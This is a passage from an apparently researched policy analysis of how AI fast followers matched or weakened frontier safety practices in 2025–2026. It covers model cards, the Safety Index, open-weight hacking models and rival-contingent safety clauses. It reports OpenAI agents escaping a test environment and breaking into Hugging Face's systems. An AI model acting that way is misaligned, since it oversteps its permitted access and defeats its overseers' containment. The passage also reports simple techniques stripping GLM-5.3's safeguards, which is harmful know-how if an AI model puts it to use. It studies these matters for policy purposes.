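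California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of its own framework, so a published promise now carries a penalty that it lacked in 2023. But a single fine is at most 0.2% of the developer's revenue, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, covers the models that the California and European laws define.

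The federal government opposes the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the ones it considers burdensome. Other states went ahead regardless. By June 2026 Illinois had approved a bill that, unlike California's and New York's, requires outside evaluation.

Legislators considered how to cover developers that follow the frontier cheaply. An early version of the RAISE Act covered models that a developer had spent $5 million or more training on a larger model's output. CSIS thinks the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 probably prompted this clause, which New York later removed. California considered letting its attorney general propose rules for developers behind the frontier, but dropped the idea. A Michigan bill still had a $5 million threshold in mid-2026, but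 was far from passing.

A computing threshold can miss a model like R1 by a wide margin. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for the model underlying R1, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The European regulator could still bring such a model under its rules by designating it, while California would need a new law.

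## What fast followers did: xAI, Meta and the Chinese open-weight developers, 2025 and 2026

The new laws apply based on training computation and did not cover many developers just behind the leaders, so in 2025 and 2026 most fast followers still decided for themselves how much of the leaders' safety practice to adopt. xAI at first skipped a document that its peers expected, but produced it later. Meta moved closer to the leaders' practices. Chinese companies published little about dangerous capabilities until late 2026, when several began publishing more within a few months.

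### Grok 4 and the strength of peer pressure

Elon Musk unveiled xAI's Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, in a livestream that promoted its benchmark scores (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). xAI released the model without a system card, although Musk had long warned that AI was dangerous (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). The company said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but didn't release the results, according to KnowTechie.

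Researchers at rival companies objected within days. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI also commented, despite his reluctance to discuss a competitor, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. He noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all usually published system cards or model cards, Futurism reports. DeepSeek was a low-cost Chinese follower, so its inclusion suggests that the expectation to publish these cards already extended beyond the three leaders.

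The episode is a fair test of whether peers can enforce a norm, because no law required a model card for Grok 4 at launch. xAI published one six weeks later, on 20 August. But the European Union's duties for the most powerful models had taken effect on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the European code. The card could have been a response to the criticism, the new legal duty, or neither.

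In the meantime, the criticism did xAI little harm. Less than a week after the launch, the US Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A buyer that large could have insisted on a model card, much as large drug companies were expected to insist on DNA screening.

OpenAI and Google had also been careless with the norm of publishing a system or model card at release. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Google released an "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, published a thin model card about three weeks later, and added detail only after that. xAI couldn't use OpenAI's excuse for Grok 4, which was its flagship model, and it took about twice as long as Google to publish a card. Still, xAI could reasonably have concluded from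 these cases that a late card was tolerable.

By 2026, xAI routinely produced model cards. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and reports tests of whether the model could help with hacking, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such information, had taken effect three months earlier, so this card is even weaker evidence of peer pressure than xAI's first.

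xAI had adopted the leaders' document, which is supposed to inform release decisions, but the tests also seem to have had little bearing on what it released. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, criticises xAI for having no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It also finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

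### Meta's move away from open weights

Meta had been the most prominent American company to publish the weights of its best models. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 a year later, both with model cards. It also tested whether Llama 3.1 gave people significant help with cyberattacks or with planning chemical and biological attacks, and concluded that it didn't. Meta had to finish its safety testing before release because it couldn't withdraw a model afterwards.

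Under the framework Meta published in February 2025, the company would keep a model internal if it posed a "high" risk, until the danger had been reduced, and would stop developing it if the risk was "critical". In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, and kept the weights private.

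Meta expanded its safety documents at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a more detailed account of how its framework identifies risks, provisions on loss of control, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. The institute's reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework. They also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines a written whistleblowing policy that looks reasonable.

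Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's improvement coincided with a shift to selling access to a private model, so it may have had commercial reasons to become more like the leaders. A company that sells such access needs filters, usage rules and customers who trust it, and it could lose business to a cheap open-weight rival that skips the filters and rules.

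### Chinese developers and two sources of safety rules

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a government security assessment and register their services. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, most of them about content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. These rules developed from China's internet controls, with little influence from Western frontier safety frameworks. They are binding, unlike anything American developers faced in 2023.

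A company could follow these rules and still publish nothing about whether its model helped people hack or make weapons. Domestic voluntary commitments didn't fill that gap. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. Their promises, which included safety teams, adversarial testing and greater transparency, resembled the pledges companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier but put less weight on thresholds at which a developer would stop.

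Chinese researchers have since worked on such thresholds. One group in Shanghai follows the if-then structure of the Western frameworks, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend work or deployment until it has reduced the risk. The group tested recent models and found that none had crossed a red line, although it couldn't rule out a meaningful biological or chemical risk for some of them. However, its framework doesn't bind the companies whose models it tests.

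The companies' own record was poor until recently. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu), Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no published safety framework. Thorbecke describes a change in the following months:

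| Company | What it had done by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page system card for Hy4, with independent tests of frontier risks |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Added new safeguards to its flagship model and kept a stronger version closed |

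Outsiders can check some of these measures much more fully than others. Tencent's card is the closest to the leaders' practice, and according to Thorbecke it made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent tests of frontier risks. An outside assessment of loss of control is also a serious step for DeepSeek, although one test doesn't commit it to testing its next model. Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest version private also has an obvious commercial benefit.

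Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home. In September 2026 China released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document that explicitly covers loss of control. Officials have also announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI systems. Thorbecke adds that a government preoccupied with control has little reason to tolerate AI systems that nobody controls. The Chinese companies seem to have borrowed the form of their new precautions, such as system cards and staged access, from Western developers. But their own government gave them a reason to adopt those precautions regardless of Western opinion.

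### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gives the best available comparison of leaders and followers over time. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The table compares that edition's overall scores with those from July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 |
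|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The three leaders' average rose from 2.17 to 2.32. The average of the four followers that appear in both editions barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.83, because xAI's fall offset the others' gains. On this measure, the followers as a group weren't catching up. The panel and the indicators changed between the editions, so small differences mean little, but those changes are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a full grade in both editions.

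Nationality doesn't explain the ranking well. The three failing companies came from the United States, China and Europe, and the European one, Mistral, came last even though Europe has the strictest AI law.

The Index has some important biases. It relies mainly on public documents, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did. The method probably favours companies that publish in English over those that report to a regulator in Chinese. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers works in Beijing. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute itself organised.

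The grades for individual areas give some idea of how much documents matter. Z.ai and Alibaba failed in risk assessment, which depends on published tests of dangerous capabilities. But in "current harms", which includes scores on safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents, both received a C-, just below Google DeepMind's C and above Meta's D-. xAI did slightly better than the Chinese companies in risk assessment but failed in current harms.

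The July edition also doesn't cover most of the recent changes in China. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and Tencent published its system card, and it didn't grade Tencent or Moonshot.

### How long the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview lasted

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organisations that maintain or defend important software, initially just 11 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

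The restriction is an unusually clear test of how a safety practice spreads, because the leader acted on a known date in response to a specific ability, and other developers approached the same ability within months.

| Date in 2026 | Developer and model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams |
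| April | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards; from May, vetted defenders could get a version with fewer |
| 14 August | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Customers of Z.ai, with limits on the most sensitive functions |
| By September | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 weights | Anyone |

OpenAI roughly caught up with Mythos Preview in less than a month, though it may have remained slightly behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. In a later round of AISI tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six.

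Like Anthropic, OpenAI limited the least restricted version of its technology to users it had vetted, but it gave access to far more people. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) describes how individuals could qualify by proving their identity, while companies applied through an account representative. In May OpenAI reserved a less guarded version of GPT-5.5 for defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

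OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic when it expanded its access programme in April. Willison (2026) notes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that OpenAI had launched the programme in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The timing of the expansion suggests rivalry, but the two leading labs had already reached similar ideas separately.

Google is harder to classify. It was among the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and it kept the weights of its Gemini models private. AISI's comparisons don't give a date when a Google model caught up, so any figure for Google's lag would be a guess.

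The US government soon reinforced the leading labs' caution. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the general public. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds, and later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. Such an order can't withdraw a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

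### How the open-weight developers caught up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models. It estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from this result whether open models would match the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

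In July, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chose, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took this as a sign that people might be more alarmed than the threat warrants.

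On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, but its ability to build attacks also grew, apparently more than the company had intended.

Z.ai responded with a shortened version of the leading labs' precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks while it ran more tests and strengthened safeguards. It also limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA, under a "trusted access" programme, a name OpenAI had already used. Once Z.ai published the weights, neither measure restricted anyone who could run the model themselves.

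Anthropic then tested the downloadable model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post describing Anthropic's results, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at about $1,200.

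| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of a program's execution, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The difference in the first row, 12% against 14%, could be chance. In the second test, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero, so GLM-5.3 had made the same kind of jump as Mythos Preview. The open-weight developers had therefore matched the restricted model about four months after its announcement, and anyone could download the matching model within about five.

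Anthropic has an interest in portraying a cheap rival as dangerous, but other testers support its main finding. The American government's AI testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox.

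GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models in August 2026. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 54% on ExploitBench, compared with 78% for Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic and OpenAI could still restrict access to their models' most advanced hacking abilities, and did. But Anthropic could no longer keep the abilities of its April model away from attackers.

A company that keeps its weights private can copy a leader's restriction and reinforce it, as OpenAI did. When a follower publishes the weights of an equally capable model, it ends the restriction for everyone, including the customers of companies that still observe it. One such follower is enough, as with GPT-2 in 2019. Z.ai largely determined how long the leaders' limits on access to these abilities lasted.

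A restriction can be worthwhile even if everyone knows it will end, and this delay had some value. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable open model, according to Fasano and colleagues. That number overstates the protection gained, because a vulnerability remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the update.

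### The case for publishing the weights

The developers of open models have good arguments, and some of their critics accept them. Users can keep their data in-house, alter the model and rely on it not to change otherwise, and AISI notes that some safety research is only possible with access to the weights. Open models are also cheaper. One of AISI's long hacking simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small company checking its own software for flaws benefits from those prices as much as an attacker does.

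Reliability became a stronger argument for open-weight models in 2026. Vonk values a model that runs on a personal computer because nobody can take it away, reprice it or quietly change it. The American government's order to suspend Fable 5 showed that users of a closed model, especially those in other countries, could lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent every accident. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with advanced hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. An incident like that weakens a leading lab's position when it asks others to hold back.

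The hardest question is how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks, called "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but is "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

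Neither the quiet month nor Black October is conclusive. Attackers may need months to turn a new tool into a campaign, so a quiet start is weak evidence of safety. Many of the disclosures came from people trying to fix software, who may have used closed models. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only if a victim visits the attacker's page.

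Most of the benefits of open weights don't depend on a model being exceptionally good at building cyberattacks. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers can use a model that is mediocre at hacking. Moonshot seems to have acted on this distinction when it reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. This protection is likely to last longer after download than refusal training, because a user has to teach the model a missing skill instead of just removing its refusals. Reducing those abilities also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills.

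## Safety commitments that depend on rivals, and what race models say about them, 2025 to mid-2026

By August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the safety policies of all three leading developers included competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises whose force depends on what rivals do. Such a promise can commit a company to match a more careful rival, or excuse it from a precaution that a less careful rival has skipped.

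### Clauses that allow for a careless rival

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. If another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

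- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework singled out its provision on rivals' systems. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival's "high-risk system", but the provision in the full text also covers the Critical level.

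The conditions are real limits, but the standard set by the last one depends on how protective the rival is. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI's filters would still be "more protective" if they stopped only 30%. The first condition also becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless, because once a dangerous model is available, another one adds less risk. Several companies could together add a lot of risk even if each could truthfully say that it had added little.

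If every developer had this clause, it couldn't start a downward spiral, because each would have to keep its safety standards above the others'. It takes one developer without the clause to bring the rest down towards its level.

OpenAI's framework also takes rivals into account in a more routine decision. When OpenAI's internal safety committee decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and the three conditions don't apply there. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

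Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains similar reasoning with fewer conditions. Google writes that some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In deciding whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google counts the extra risk from its own release as probably low. It can also judge its security against theft adequate if other developers protect similar models to the same standard. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce when a rival's weak safeguards have affected its decision, or to remain more careful than that rival.

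The same version of Google's framework that widened its exceptions also strengthened its precautions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, says it tracks some risks earlier and recommends a higher level of security, but still relies on Google's internal judgement.

### How Anthropic reversed its starting point

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would then also make the case to the US government for regulation.

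Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional, though few people seem to have read it that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite for version 3, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always flagged that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't adhere to similar ones. But he concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

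Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic had previously planned strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now plans weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, its own plan for more dangerous models used to include protecting model weights from theft by hostile states. Anthropic now recommends this protection for the whole industry and says it can't commit to it alone.

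The old and new policies differ most when nobody knows what rival developers are doing. Without evidence about rivals, the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one leaves the weaker ones in place. If everyone knew exactly what every developer was doing, the two policies might lead to the same decision.

Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on what its rivals do. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months. In each report, the company describes the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

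### The cases in Appendix A

Anthropic's contingent promises are in Appendix A of its policy. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, lists three situations. The table includes a fourth that is not in the appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
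| Strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |
| A close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong measures, or in which nobody can tell | Nothing specific to this situation | No |

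A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The July version clarifies that a steady pace of progress wouldn't count, even if Anthropic thought progress would have been far slower without AI's help. The first two promises don't apply to any model below this level, however good it is at hacking or biology.

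In the first case, Anthropic is far enough ahead that it can wait. Its promise to do so ends if it loses that lead, so a fast follower can end the delay just by catching up, without releasing anything dangerous. In October 2026, Anthropic's best model was one point ahead of OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index, a lead too small to allow much delay.

The second case is the closest to a race to the top, because each careful company would give the others a reason to be careful. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one competitor can prevent it from applying, either by being reckless or by publishing too little for Anthropic to judge its safeguards. How many competitors are relevant depends on the word "soon", which the policy doesn't define. A company that usually trails by four to seven months, as the best open-weight models recently did in hacking, could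 easily qualify.

The third case applies at any level of capability and is the easiest to trigger. A newcomer that invented a cheap and effective filter could raise Anthropic's standard this way. The limit on cost means Anthropic doesn't have to adopt a rival's expensive precaution, such as a long delay.

The situation that the appendix doesn't cover looks like the most likely one. The leading developers are close together, several followers are not far behind, and none of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index scored above a C+. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the appendix, but that is not a commitment to pause.

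If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, the policy requires its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the report. These steps make the decision more visible and harder to take casually, but they don't prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

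### Whether the weakest developers would set the pace

Anthropic defends these changes by arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. In its February announcement, it also gave two practical reasons: tests had proved too ambiguous to convince others that a threshold had been crossed, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The company could have kept its old promise by defining the next level of safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

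The argument is strongest when the paused company is small, its rivals are close behind and its safety research helps everyone. It is weaker, as GovAI's reviewers point out, if a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. A company that gave up a lot by stopping work would send a credible signal of danger. Acknowledging the danger in a Risk Report while justifying a release won't have the same effect.

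Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier makes the world safer. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same claim. If they all do, none of them pauses, even if each would prefer a general pause.

GovAI's reviewers raise several other objections:

- If the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.
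- It could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff.
- It largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress.
- Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may use its retreat as an excuse for their own, without adding Risk Reports in exchange.

The last objection is that a leader such as Anthropic, which helped to spread a norm, can also spread a weaker version of it. Norms can therefore weaken even if new entrants aren't the cause.

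Even so, the reviewers ended up more positive than they began. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break under pressure. They also accepted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop. Their judgement of Anthropic's choice seems fair, but it also means that the promise to pause was probably worth less than many people thought.

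### Changes that companies didn't announce

A company whose safeguards depend on its rivals' safeguards has to know what those rivals have promised. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how much a reader could learn about changes to a safety framework from the developer's explanation.

Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks of 12 developers. Seven had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions in detail:

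1. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and looked for new ones.
2. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied, how binding it was or what would follow from a bad test result.
3. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's changelog, announcement or marked-up text would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
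4. Under the strict standard, a change was "silent" if the reader wouldn't learn this. Under the lenient standard, it was silent only if the company hadn't even mentioned the general type of commitment.

For eight of the pairs, the company had published an explanation that Zhu could assess this way. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The two figures differ because some explanations were vague, such as a statement that a group of requirements had become less prescriptive. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no explanation.

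Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less prominent document. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Anthropic was unusually open about its main reason for rewriting its policy in the third version, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the strict standard. Of the 86, 56 weakened the policy, four strengthened it and 26 were additions. One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up texts, which show every edit, for five of its eight revisions but not for this one, its largest. OpenAI's 2025 revision replaced a promise to keep enabling "external research and government access" with a discretionary provision on outside testing, and its 12-item changelog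 omitted this change.

The 75% figure makes the overall record look worse than it is because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Google and Meta each went against the trend in their latest revisions, where most changes to existing commitments made them stronger.

The study's main weakness is that only Zhu checked the coding by hand. A Claude model did the first round, and other runs and models from the same family did the reliability checks. The runs and models agreed well on whether a change was material and less well on whether the company had properly announced it. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the staff who write a changelog may simply describe the changes they care about. The study also doesn't test whether competition caused the weakenings.

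Still, a company that relies on its rivals' announcements will tend to overestimate how strict their policies remain. This makes it harder to establish the "strong evidence" of good safeguards that Anthropic's second case requires, or to confirm that a rival has fallen below a comparable standard, as OpenAI's clause requires. Laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 require companies to explain or justify changes to their frameworks, but a general explanation can satisfy these laws. Zhu proposes that companies also list every material change and state whether it makes the framework stricter or looser.

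### How much safety a lead can buy

In its first case, Anthropic assumes that a company with a large enough lead can be careful without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how large that lead has to be in a simple mathematical model of a race.

In one race model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

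Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts second place instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*

The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as *Δ* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team has a reason to cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, for instance, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the second team could win with a level just under 0.15, and it would prefer a 15% chance of success to the leader's victory. If the leader chose 0.25, the second team would have to give up all its safety to overtake, and would gain nothing.

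A lead in the model is a fraction of the time a team would save by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save 12 months, a three-month lead is 0.25. For each lead, the table shows how high the leader can raise the chance of avoiding a disaster without falling behind.

| Lead over the second team | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 50% |
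| 6 months | 50% | 100% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% |

A lead allows more safety when precautions cause less delay. If dropping them all would save only three months, a three-month lead would be enough for complete safety, even between bitter rivals. Nobody knows how much time AI precautions take, and it probably differs a great deal between a filter and a long pause. In this model, a follower can influence the leader without doing anything reckless, as long as it is close enough that it could win by being reckless.

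Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67% if every team knows all the capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Public rankings of AI models provide this kind of information. The model doesn't treat safety measures as a secret that teams could reveal, so the result isn't an argument for hiding them.

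Because the model ends when the first team wins, it probably understates the influence of slower followers. Z.ai was months behind the leaders in 2026 and was never going to win, yet the weights it published still undid a restriction the leaders had maintained.

### What 338 people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in this kind of race. They paired 338 participants, who chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

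Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, which applied if the player won or tied. A player who chose Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

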